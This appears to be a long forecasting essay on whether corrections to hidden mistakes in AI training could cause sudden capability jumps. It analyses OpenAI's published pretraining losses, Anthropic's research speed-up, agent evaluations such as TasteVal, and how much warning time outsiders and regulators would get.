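Pachocki published the record to support a proposal for shared limits on AI development. It gives the losses of 13 base models, which are models as they stand straight after pretraining, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of the training data. Some of the values appear in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, and others in an article about Anthropic's reply by Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the right token:

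| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% |

According to thezvi, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and the loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, but GPT-6.2 did far better than both, and an unreleased model did better still.

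METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the later rate would lower the loss by 0.117, about as much as five years at the earlier rate.

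But the earlier rate of 0.022 a year is a poor baseline, because the first line averages a steep drop and a plateau. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four months apart, and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, which were about two years apart. OpenAI's loss had therefore fallen quickly before it started to do so again in 2026.

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are so close that the three may share one pretrained model. If so, the plateau is partly due to OpenAI reusing an old base model while it worked on reinforcement learning, and there were fewer failed attempts to improve pretraining than the number of points suggests.

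### How much computation the fall is worth

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much extra computation would have produced the same fall. The answer depends on the floor, the loss that no model can go below. KIberblick reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure, and that he expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so he must think the floor is lower than that. For an assumed floor E, moving from a loss of 0.903 to a loss of L is worth:

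((0.903 − E)/(L − E))^(1/0.178)

| Assumed floor | From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | From GPT-4o to the model at 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 1.7 times | 36 times |

The exponent comes from much smaller models and ordinary web text, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A loss floor of zero is also unrealistic, because nobody can predict code perfectly.

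Even so, the last column helps judge how much of the fall a correction could explain. The previous section's middle estimate for the hidden overhang was a factor of 2. With a floor of 0.5, a correction of that size would lower the loss from 0.903 to about 0.856, a third of the fall. So fixing one mistake as harmful as the 2020 scaling rule probably couldn't have caused the whole fall. That would take fixing several such mistakes, fixing one much worse mistake, or other causes as well.

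The GPT-4.5 column is surprising too. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o, yet training as efficient as GPT-4o's would have reached GPT-4.5's lower loss with less than twice GPT-4o's computation. Mertens and colleagues also found that GPT-4.5 scored much worse on exam questions than their estimate of its training computation implied. Something may have gone wrong in its pretraining, and its developers said the run was unlikely to be free of bugs. But GPT-4o may have seen more code in training, which would make it look better on this test than it is.

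### What the explanations predict

Five explanations could account for the fall, separately or together:

| Explanation | Loss plotted against training computation | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired pretraining and a backlog of research | Models from the plateau lie above the curve that later models follow | The fall slows once the backlog is used up |
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one curve | The loss falls only as fast as budgets allow |
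| Better data | New models lie below the old curve, especially on code | The fall slows when improved data runs short |
| AI-driven research | Each new model lies further below the old curve | The fall continues or speeds up as AI improves |
| A faulty measurement | The fall shrinks or disappears on other text | Nothing in particular |

### Repaired pretraining and spare computing power

The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the fall to a combination of three causes. In this account, OpenAI first solved the problems that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. It then applied two years of ordinary human research it had been unable to use at full scale. Finally, it trained a few progressively larger models on computing power that had built up in the meantime.

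gw's evidence is mostly about timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves enough time for a few larger runs if they overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its report.

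The three causes correspond to three of the overhangs described in the first section. The accumulated research was a stock of unused discoveries, and the spare chips were unused hardware. Only the pretraining problems could have been engineering mistakes in the strict sense, and they may have come from something else, such as unreliable hardware or a shortage of good data.

There is no public evidence of a specific bug or wrong setting that OpenAI fixed before the loss fell, and no published measurement of how much any fix helped. Brockman's remark is about research in general, and as an executive describing a new model, he had an obvious reason to make it sound important.

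The order of the models is another problem for gw. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so about four fifths of the fall from 0.903 to 0.76 came after GPT-5.5. If Spud, which supposedly brought together two years of research, was GPT-5.5 or an earlier model, it improved the loss very little. The later, larger runs would then have to account for most of the fall, or some of the research must have gone into later models. Spud could still have been a large advance if OpenAI trained it with far less computation than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount used for either model.

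### Larger runs and better data

Steady growth in computing power can't produce a fall like this. Along a fixed scaling law, each doubling of compute removes the same percentage of the reducible loss, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each time, and the curve flattens if compute grows at a constant rate. For larger runs to explain the break, the compute used per run must have started growing much faster in early 2026.

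OpenAI may have caught up on a postponed scale-up. If its chips multiplied while its pretraining runs stayed the same size, it could have done so within a few months. Assuming a loss floor of 0.5, it would have needed about 12 times the computation for the whole fall, or 8 times for the part after GPT-5.5. A developer that has postponed a scale-up for two years could plausibly manage either increase. But larger runs weren't the only way to make progress in this period, since Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

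Better training data is one simple explanation for the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best-documented open training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

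The recipes in this experiment included hyperparameters, optimisers and network designs, so most of the mistakes discussed so far would affect only the smaller of the two gains. But frontier runs are more than a million times larger, and the relative sizes of the gains may be different there. Raschka also expects future pretraining gains to come partly from dull work such as deciding how much code to include. More code in the training text would directly lower a loss that OpenAI measures on code.

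### AI-driven research

AI systems speeding up OpenAI's pretraining research is a weak explanation for the start of the fall, because of the timing. They could have done so by late 2026, when they were doing a large share of the research at frontier companies. But METR's chart uses release dates, and most of the work on a model comes months earlier. The forum writer dprkay (2026) guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that a better algorithm takes three to six months to show up in a pretrained model. The research behind the models of early 2026 would then date mostly from 2025 or before, when AI agents were much less capable.

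The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues about a new language model codenamed Garlic. It was doing well against Google's and Anthropic's latest models in OpenAI's tests of coding and reasoning. If Garlic was among the improved base models, OpenAI had made its pretraining breakthrough before the break in the chart.

The speed-up is also too large for AI help alone to explain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, a company needs k² times the labour to make algorithms improve k times as fast without more computing power for experiments. If the sevenfold change in loss reflected sevenfold faster research, OpenAI would have needed about 49 times the labour in early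 2026. Anthropic's staff informally estimated the boost from AI at about 12 times in autumn 2026. Loss doesn't translate directly into research speed, but the gap between 12 and 49 is large.

AI may well have contributed more to the models that followed GPT-5.5. Pachocki expects AI's main effect to come later. According to KIberblick, he thinks that from 2027 AI research could see a burst of advances like the recent one in mathematics, which suggests he doesn't regard the 2026 fall in loss as that burst.

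### Faults in the measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small. A small sample shouldn't create a break by itself, because all the models read the same text and an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss. But it could make the size of the fall unrepresentative.

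A change of tokenizer could distort the curve more. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for that. Loss per token depends on how much text each token holds:

loss per token = loss per byte × bytes per token

Suppose the new tokens hold 5% more text. A model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 would then score about 0.956 instead of 0.91, and GPT-4o's 0.903 would be equivalent to 0.86 with the old tokenizer. GPT-4o's pretraining would be considerably better than GPT-4's, even though their raw scores are nearly equal. Comparing the raw scores would therefore make the plateau look too flat and exaggerate the break.

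It can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI also changed tokenizers then. For a new tokenizer alone to lower the loss from 0.903 to 0.76, each token would have to hold 16% less text on average. Developers rarely shorten tokens that much, because shorter tokens make models more expensive to run.

Ord has also objected that code is a misleading test, because developers have trained recent models more heavily on code. Ivanov tested this by measuring open models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated and predicted capability about equally well. This weakens Ord's objection, but OpenAI may have shifted its training further towards code than the developers of those open models did.

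A fixed sample of code may also become easier to predict over time, because programmers publish new code that uses the same tools and conventions, and later models learn from it. Loss on the sample would normally decline gradually as a result, but if OpenAI kept one base model for two years and then trained a new one on recent data, the whole decline would appear at once.

The fall is unlikely to be only an artefact. KIberblick reports that, by Pachocki's account, models with a loss below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and computer security. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Better reinforcement learning could have contributed to these results, so they don't confirm the size of the fall, but they do show that the models had become much stronger.

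### Capability scores that don't match

If pretraining suddenly improved, we might expect a similar break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the forum writer nostalgebraist finds only one break in OpenAI's scores, in mid-to-late 2024, when they began to rise about twice as fast. They have risen at a roughly constant rate since.

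The index therefore began rising faster while OpenAI's loss was flat, and didn't visibly speed up again when the loss fell. According to Kaplan's figures, which Faisal reports, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores 137, below o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the rise from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

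Kaplan concludes that a given loss sets a minimum for a model's capability but no maximum, which offers one way to reconcile the two records. Reinforcement learning may have lifted OpenAI's models far above the minimum in 2024 and 2025. As further gains from it became harder to find, better pretraining may have become the main source of progress, keeping total progress on a straight line.

The index may also be bad at detecting sudden changes. dprkay notes that researchers design benchmarks in response to new models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, which could make the scores look artificially straight. Whether an acceleration shows up also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* reports no acceleration on one of its four measures, even around the arrival of reasoning models. That measure gives models only five attempts to submit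 working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions.

But a missing break is some evidence that the fall in loss exaggerates what OpenAI gained. In Ivanov's open models, about half of the growth in ECI came with lower loss. If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, a sevenfold change in the rate of improvement should have been easy to see, unless other sources of progress slowed at about the same time.

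### Anthropic's speed-up

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. The curve runs from the first Claude model to the company's most capable internal system and, like OpenAI's, falls over time. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their scores on the capability index rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

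The debate about Anthropic has mostly concerned those capability scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, though Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to a summary by Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, it found that capability rose about twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as before. It also found that the speed-up may have started for a mixture of reasons, but that AI automation is probably the main reason it has continued. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the uncertainty range for this factor of two at about 1.3 to 3 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems).

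nostalgebraist has a different explanation. Anthropic's scores show no speed-up in 2024, when OpenAI's did. They show one in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If a new cause had arrived in 2025, the frontier as a whole should by now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning as OpenAI had, about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were still too weak in 2024.

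Here, a developer would be catching up with a known method. This resembles gw's account, in which OpenAI was early in reinforcement learning and late in improving its pretraining, but with the two stages reversed. Neither account requires a bug, because each company could have become suddenly stronger by adopting something it already knew how to do or by learning from a competitor.

A sustained speed-up is compatible with nostalgebraist's reading, because OpenAI's scores also kept rising at their new rate after 2024. Anthropic's Sonnet models fit that reading less well, because they had already gained ten points by early 2025 while their loss stayed constant. That gain could have been the start of the same improvement on a smaller scale.

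METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, so its judgement deserves considerable weight. But outsiders can't check its reasons because of the redactions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to dprkay, METR confidently ruled out one alternative, that Anthropic's training computation had started to grow faster. One of the Anthropic researchers METR quoted favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

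Other writers give AI some of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which:

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. But a company would also want to give its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. If it quadruples that computing power as well, progress becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. With this correction, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

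In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that most of the evidence points to more productive research, but that progress had also become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models plus a smaller increase in the rate, to about 1.6 times the old rate. With so few models, the scores can fit a jump, a steady acceleration or a mixture of the two.

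### Data that would separate the explanations

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of time, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. If GPT-4.5 lay well above a curve through GPT-4 and the models of 2026, that would also suggest that something had held back OpenAI's pretraining in between.

The start date of each OpenAI pretraining run would also help, by showing which improvements came before AI agents could have contributed much. Losses per byte on several kinds of text would remove the tokenizer problem and show how much of the fall came from training on more code.

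None of this would distinguish a repaired mistake from a new method. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to start from its 2024 training recipe and add the later changes one at a time, as Porian and colleagues did with the 2020 scaling rule. The experiment wouldn't need frontier-sized models unless the mistake got worse with scale. OpenAI could then say which changes made training work as its engineers had intended, which applied known research and which were new inventions.

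Future losses will provide some evidence even if OpenAI publishes nothing else. If the company was fixing a backlog of old problems, the fall should slow within a year or so, perhaps to the rate that its usual improvements in budgets and methods produce. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would go from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months, and the fall would be much harder to explain as the repair of old problems.

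## Whether corrections arrive at once or gradually

Even a large hidden overhang would cause a jump only if developers could correct their mistakes quickly and cheaply and the gains arrived together.

### From gains to months

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Computer chess ratings, for example, jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress.

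For AI training, the conversion needs an annual rate. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated from benchmarks, a correction worth k times the computation brings progress forward by:

months = 12 × ln(k)/ln(6)

The last column below assumes that the developer also triples its training computation every year. This makes the old trend steeper, so the same correction is a smaller jump relative to it.

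| Value of the correction | Months of progress | Months if computation also triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the computation | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| 3 times | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 15.4 | 9.6 |

The middle column is nearly 30% higher than it would be at the tenfold rate of the previous sections.

### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 37 technological trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and an Egyptian pyramid almost five times as tall as any earlier structure. Five more events brought between ten and a hundred years of progress. Jumps are probably rarer than these numbers suggest because, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* points out,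 the researchers mostly chose cases that already looked discontinuous.

We can learn little from this record about corrections to AI training, because AI Impacts counted only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. At the sixfold annual rate, ten years of progress is a 60-million-fold gain in efficiency. The high estimate for the hidden overhang was tenfold, or about fifteen months of progress. A correction that put one developer that far ahead would matter a great deal to its competitors but would be far too small for AI Impacts to count.

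The ten events also had causes other than fixing mistakes. The George Washington Bridge comes closest to being a corrected mistake, since its designers followed a new theory and left out the trusses that long suspension bridges usually had. Under the strict definition, though, even this design change counts as an invention.

The size of a jump also depends on which trend you fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warships seem to have followed. The size of any jump in OpenAI's loss record also depends on the trend chosen.

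One forum writer reviewed the histories of 50 technologies and judged that about a quarter had a big jump at some point. Rohin Shah found that figure reasonable, but thought a big jump just as AI reaches human level was much less likely, because that is only one moment in the technology's history and nobody can point to a likely cause. Shah also expects 60 years of work on AI to have used up many of the easy gains. The gains from fixing hidden mistakes may remain, however, because researchers fix only the mistakes they notice.

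### The case for gradual change

Ryan Greenblatt expects even most breakthroughs to arrive gradually. His example is reasoning models, arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the year and a half before he wrote. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, long before it released o1. He gives roughly a 10% chance that a breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level in about a month. He gives about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to a milder case in which very powerful AI arrives while a method less than a year old is substantially speeding up progress. These estimates are for new methods. Most corrections add less capability than a new method does, so a correction is even less likely to have such an effect.

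Developers also test changes on small models first. Shah imagines a developer that wants to use 10,000 times the earlier computation on a promising method. A trial run at 100 times would add only 1% to the computation, so the developer would be foolish to skip it. By the time the method reaches full size, smaller models have already shown part of the gain. Small trials are less likely to reveal the gain from fixing a mistake. A developer may fix a bug as routine maintenance without measuring the effect at any size, and a mistake that gets worse with scale looks unimportant in a small trial.

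Small corrections average out as well. Suppose a developer makes 30 corrections a year at random times, each equivalent to 1% more computation. Together they improve efficiency by a factor of 1.35, the upper end of the earlier rough estimate for a year. Each quarter has 7.5 corrections on average, typically varying by about 2.7. Each correction is equivalent to two days of progress, so a quarter's corrections typically put the developer less than a week ahead of or behind the trend. If a single correction supplied the whole factor of 1.35, three of the year's four quarters would have no gain from corrections, and the other would have a jump equivalent to two months of progress.

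Fixing mistakes therefore leads to smooth progress only if the mistakes are many and small, rather than few and big. The 20 improvements Karpathy's agent found were small, but the 2020 scaling rule was a big mistake.

The best available models improve even more gradually if competitors find the same errors at different times. If a developer three months behind the leader makes a correction worth 4.6 months of progress, the frontier advances by only 1.6 months' worth. It jumps by the full amount only if the leader finds the mistake first, and the leader keeps the extra lead only until the others find it too. After DeepMind published the corrected scaling rule, its competitors could adopt it without repeating the experiments. A developer that kept such a finding secret could stay ahead for longer.

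### The case for sudden gains

A pretraining correction doesn't benefit users until the developer trains a new model. If a developer starts one large run a year, all 30 corrections in the example arrive in a single step worth two months of progress, even if engineers found them steadily throughout the year. Greenblatt acknowledges that infrequent large runs can make progress jumpier. Corrections to reinforcement learning and serving can reach users sooner.

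But if a developer has always released its corrections in bundles, the past trend already consists of steps, and another step of the usual size would not be surprising. A jump above the trend requires an unusually large bundle, which might build up if the developer goes a long time without a successful run. That may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, after its pretraining loss had barely changed for almost three years.

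Safety restrictions can also delay corrections and cause them to arrive together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers in that position can keep finding corrections on the unrestricted models and later apply them all to the restricted one. It is unknown whether OpenAI's researchers did so.

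Faults can also hide each other. Suppose two faults each keep a model from scoring above 60% on a test. An engineer who corrects one sees no improvement and may undo the correction. Correcting the other then produces the whole gain at once. Gundlach and colleagues' tests of single components are consistent with such effects. But hidden faults can slow progress. If one fault makes every run collapse early, engineers can't see what would go wrong later in training, so they have to find and fix the faults one after another.

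### When a small gain becomes useful

A small gain can suddenly matter to users if it makes a model good enough for a new task. In a 2021 online discussion of how abruptly AI would advance, Paul Christiano argued that GPT-3 fitted his view that progress is continuous. Another participant supported him with a chart of scores on Penn Treebank, a standard text-prediction test, in which GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend.

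Branwen replied that the chart didn't show what a model would be able to do. He argued that nobody could have told from the scores that a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character would be useful while one with 0.90 would be largely useless. Nor had anybody predicted how large a model had to be before it could learn a new task from a few examples. He suspects that the smooth curve averages hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which improves steeply and then levels off.

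Others in the discussion objected that many useful abilities do follow the loss closely. In one Google study, human ratings of a chatbot's answers for sensibleness and specificity rose almost linearly as its perplexity fell.

A simple calculation illustrates how sharply a correction might improve performance. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The model then succeeds 0.98^100, or 13%, of the time. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, a correction equivalent to doubling computation cuts errors by 12% and raises the success rate to 17%. One equivalent to ten times the computation cuts errors by a third and raises the success rate to 26%. Neither correction takes the model from useless to reliable, which would require an ability that depends much more steeply on loss.

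A fixed minimum requirement can still make gradual improvement appear as a sudden jump. Grace's best example is the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could compete with ships for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919, two pilots did so and crossed about four times as fast as the record-holding liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once.

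A threshold makes a correction more noticeable, but the correction still saves the same number of months. A correction that doubles efficiency lets a model cross the threshold less than five months earlier.

### Agents that search for mistakes

People usually find mistakes one at a time because reading and testing code is slow. Thousands of AI agents could in principle search a developer's whole codebase in the same week, and the developer's corrections would then no longer be spread over the year.

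OpenAI's agents already do related work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the rise may be due to researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but still criticised agents' research judgement.

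Agents seem better at some parts of this work than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a finished model. If these results carry over to hidden mistakes, agents will find it easier to spot a fault in a training run than to rewrite inference software.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal experience implies, which would make the real figure about 12 minutes. Unreliable agents can still help search for mistakes, because a false alarm does little harm if somebody checks it, but people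 would then have a lot of checking to do.

### What TasteVal measured

Checking whether a change helps usually means running experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It has eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and training language models, and their details are secret so that no model can train on them. The model under test describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

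Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as a human expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months since then (interval 1.7 to 5.0).

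Agents are reaching a given result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is not improving any faster than before. Relative to the experts' results, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. This suggests that agents could quickly use up a stock of easy corrections without adding much to it.

The experiments support the same conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a new invention. The more successful attempts mostly combined published methods, and the less successful ones mostly tuned existing recipes. The lack of inventions matters little in a search for mistakes, because the strict definition excludes corrections that require an invention.

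However, real mistakes are harder to find than the improvements in these tasks, because nobody tells the agent how to measure success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at recognising when an improvement was due to luck. The best human researchers first measured how much identical runs differed, then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

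Models may also be worse than experienced researchers at deciding which problems deserve an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

### Why confirmation still needs computation

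An agent may suggest a better setting within minutes, but training runs are noisy, so confirming a small gain takes many of them. Suppose the gain is as large as the standard deviation across identical runs. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 16 runs with the change and 16 without. A gain half as large requires about 63 of each. No developer can do this many runs with full-size models, so developers have to rely on small ones.

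Plain bugs are an exception because engineers can see that, for example, swapped rows and columns are wrong without knowing how much harm they do. Agents could therefore help a developer correct hundreds of bugs without measuring the value of each. Bad settings and design flaws usually have to be tested with training runs, because the code does what its programmers intended.

A developer can save computation by testing many changes together, which is another reason for corrections to arrive in bundles. For example, 100 corrections that each improve efficiency by 0.5% would together improve it by a factor of 1.65 if their effects multiplied, a much easier change to detect than the effect of any one correction. But if a few of the changes are harmful, the developer may reject the whole bundle or adopt the harmful changes along with the good ones.

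The time spent on confirmation also limits how much agents can speed up the whole process. Suppose finding a mistake takes 60% of the time and confirming the correction takes 40%. If agents find mistakes ten times as fast, the whole process becomes 2.2 times as fast. Even if finding mistakes took no time, the process would become only 2.5 times as fast.

OpenAI reported in September that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen during 2026 and reached a record in August. Use of agents had also increased, but so had OpenAI's computing power, which grew significantly, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. OpenAI said that computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

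Davidson points out that Anthropic's recent speed-up happened without faster growth in computation, which counts against the view that computation strictly limits research. He still finds it plausible that computation will become the bottleneck later.

Better predictions could reduce the need for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. Models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and if the trend continues, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Until then, developers will have to run most of the experiments.

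### One-off gains and lasting changes

A correction equivalent to doubling a developer's computation puts the developer 4.6 months ahead of its old path, and the lead normally stays at 4.6 months. If progress instead becomes 1.6 times as fast, the lead grows by 0.6 months every month, so it reaches 4.6 months in less than eight months and exceeds 14 months after two years.

Grace's cases include both patterns. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids within about a hundred years, but nobody built anything taller than the last for nearly four thousand years. By contrast, the first of a new class of superconductors, discovered in 1986, worked at about 30 degrees above absolute zero, close to the existing trend. Others in the class worked at over 90 degrees the following year and at about 125 by 1988, and the record kept rising.

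Correcting old mistakes can make a developer look for a while as if it has permanently sped up. The Rundown AI, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic, puts progress there at 1.9 times the old rate, which would add almost 11 months of extra progress in a year. To explain that alone, corrections would need to have the same effect as about five times the computation, or more if growing computation had contributed to the old rate. The middle estimate for the hidden overhang is a factor of 2, which would run out after about five months. Anthropic's speed-up is therefore probably too large and too long to be the result of corrected mistakes alone.

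Some corrections could have a lasting effect on the rate of progress. Fixing a flaw that worsens with scale, for example, helps larger training runs more. For the C^0.9 flaw described earlier, the gain grows by a factor of 1.26 with each tenfold increase in training computation. A corrected model might also be better at finding the next mistake. But this would keep accelerating progress only if each round of corrections made the next one faster, even as the remaining mistakes became harder to find.

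Agents will also introduce mistakes. OpenAI's researchers are writing code faster with agents' help, and new code has new bugs. If agents introduce mistakes about as fast as they remove them, developers will keep making corrections indefinitely instead of fixing everything at once.

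## What hidden mistakes mean for warning time

The fifth premise of the argument for a jump is that the gains from fixing mistakes arrive before anyone outside the developer can react. Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of a capability and the arrival of a full-strength model that has it. It depends on which kind of mistake the developer fixes and on what outsiders can measure.

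### From correction to finished model

Suppose an engineer discovers that a bad setting wastes half of the computation in pretraining. The engineer tries a better value on small models and then on larger ones, to check that the gain doesn't disappear with scale. The developer then has to pretrain a new full-size model, put it through reinforcement learning, test it and release it. Correcting a mistake in reinforcement learning or serving takes fewer of these stages:

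| Stage | Pretraining mistake | Reinforcement-learning mistake | Serving mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 weeks | hours to days |
| Confirmation at larger scale | 2–6 weeks | 1–3 weeks | hours to days |
| Full pretraining run | 13–17 weeks | none | none |
| Post-training | 4–8 weeks | 3–8 weeks | none |
| Final tests and release | 2–6 weeks | 1–4 weeks | days |
| Total | 5–9 months | 6–17 weeks | days |

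The pretraining run's length of three to four months comes from the outside estimates, and the other figures are rough guesses. In the table, the corrected pretrained model exists after about four to six months, fairly close to dprkay's guess of three to six.

Some corrections take less time. Plain bugs need little confirmation, and a developer can get part of the benefit without starting again by repairing a run already under way, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Companies also sometimes wait on purpose. Faisal reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about AI systems improving themselves.

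Employees can also use the finished model before the public hears about it, during the final weeks of testing or for much longer if the company keeps it internal. An outsider who first learns of the model on release day has had no warning time.

Fixes to how a model is served come with the least warning, but they only release ability that the finished model already had. Fixes to reinforcement learning are more worrying, because a frontier developer could probably get one as valuable as the change of number format into a finished model within a few months.

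### Signs that would show it in advance

Training computation is the easiest thing for a government to track, but tracking it would not detect a gain in capability from correcting a mistake, because the corrected run uses the same chips for the same length of time. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier stayed below that level. A developer that corrects a mistake can get more capability without going over the threshold.

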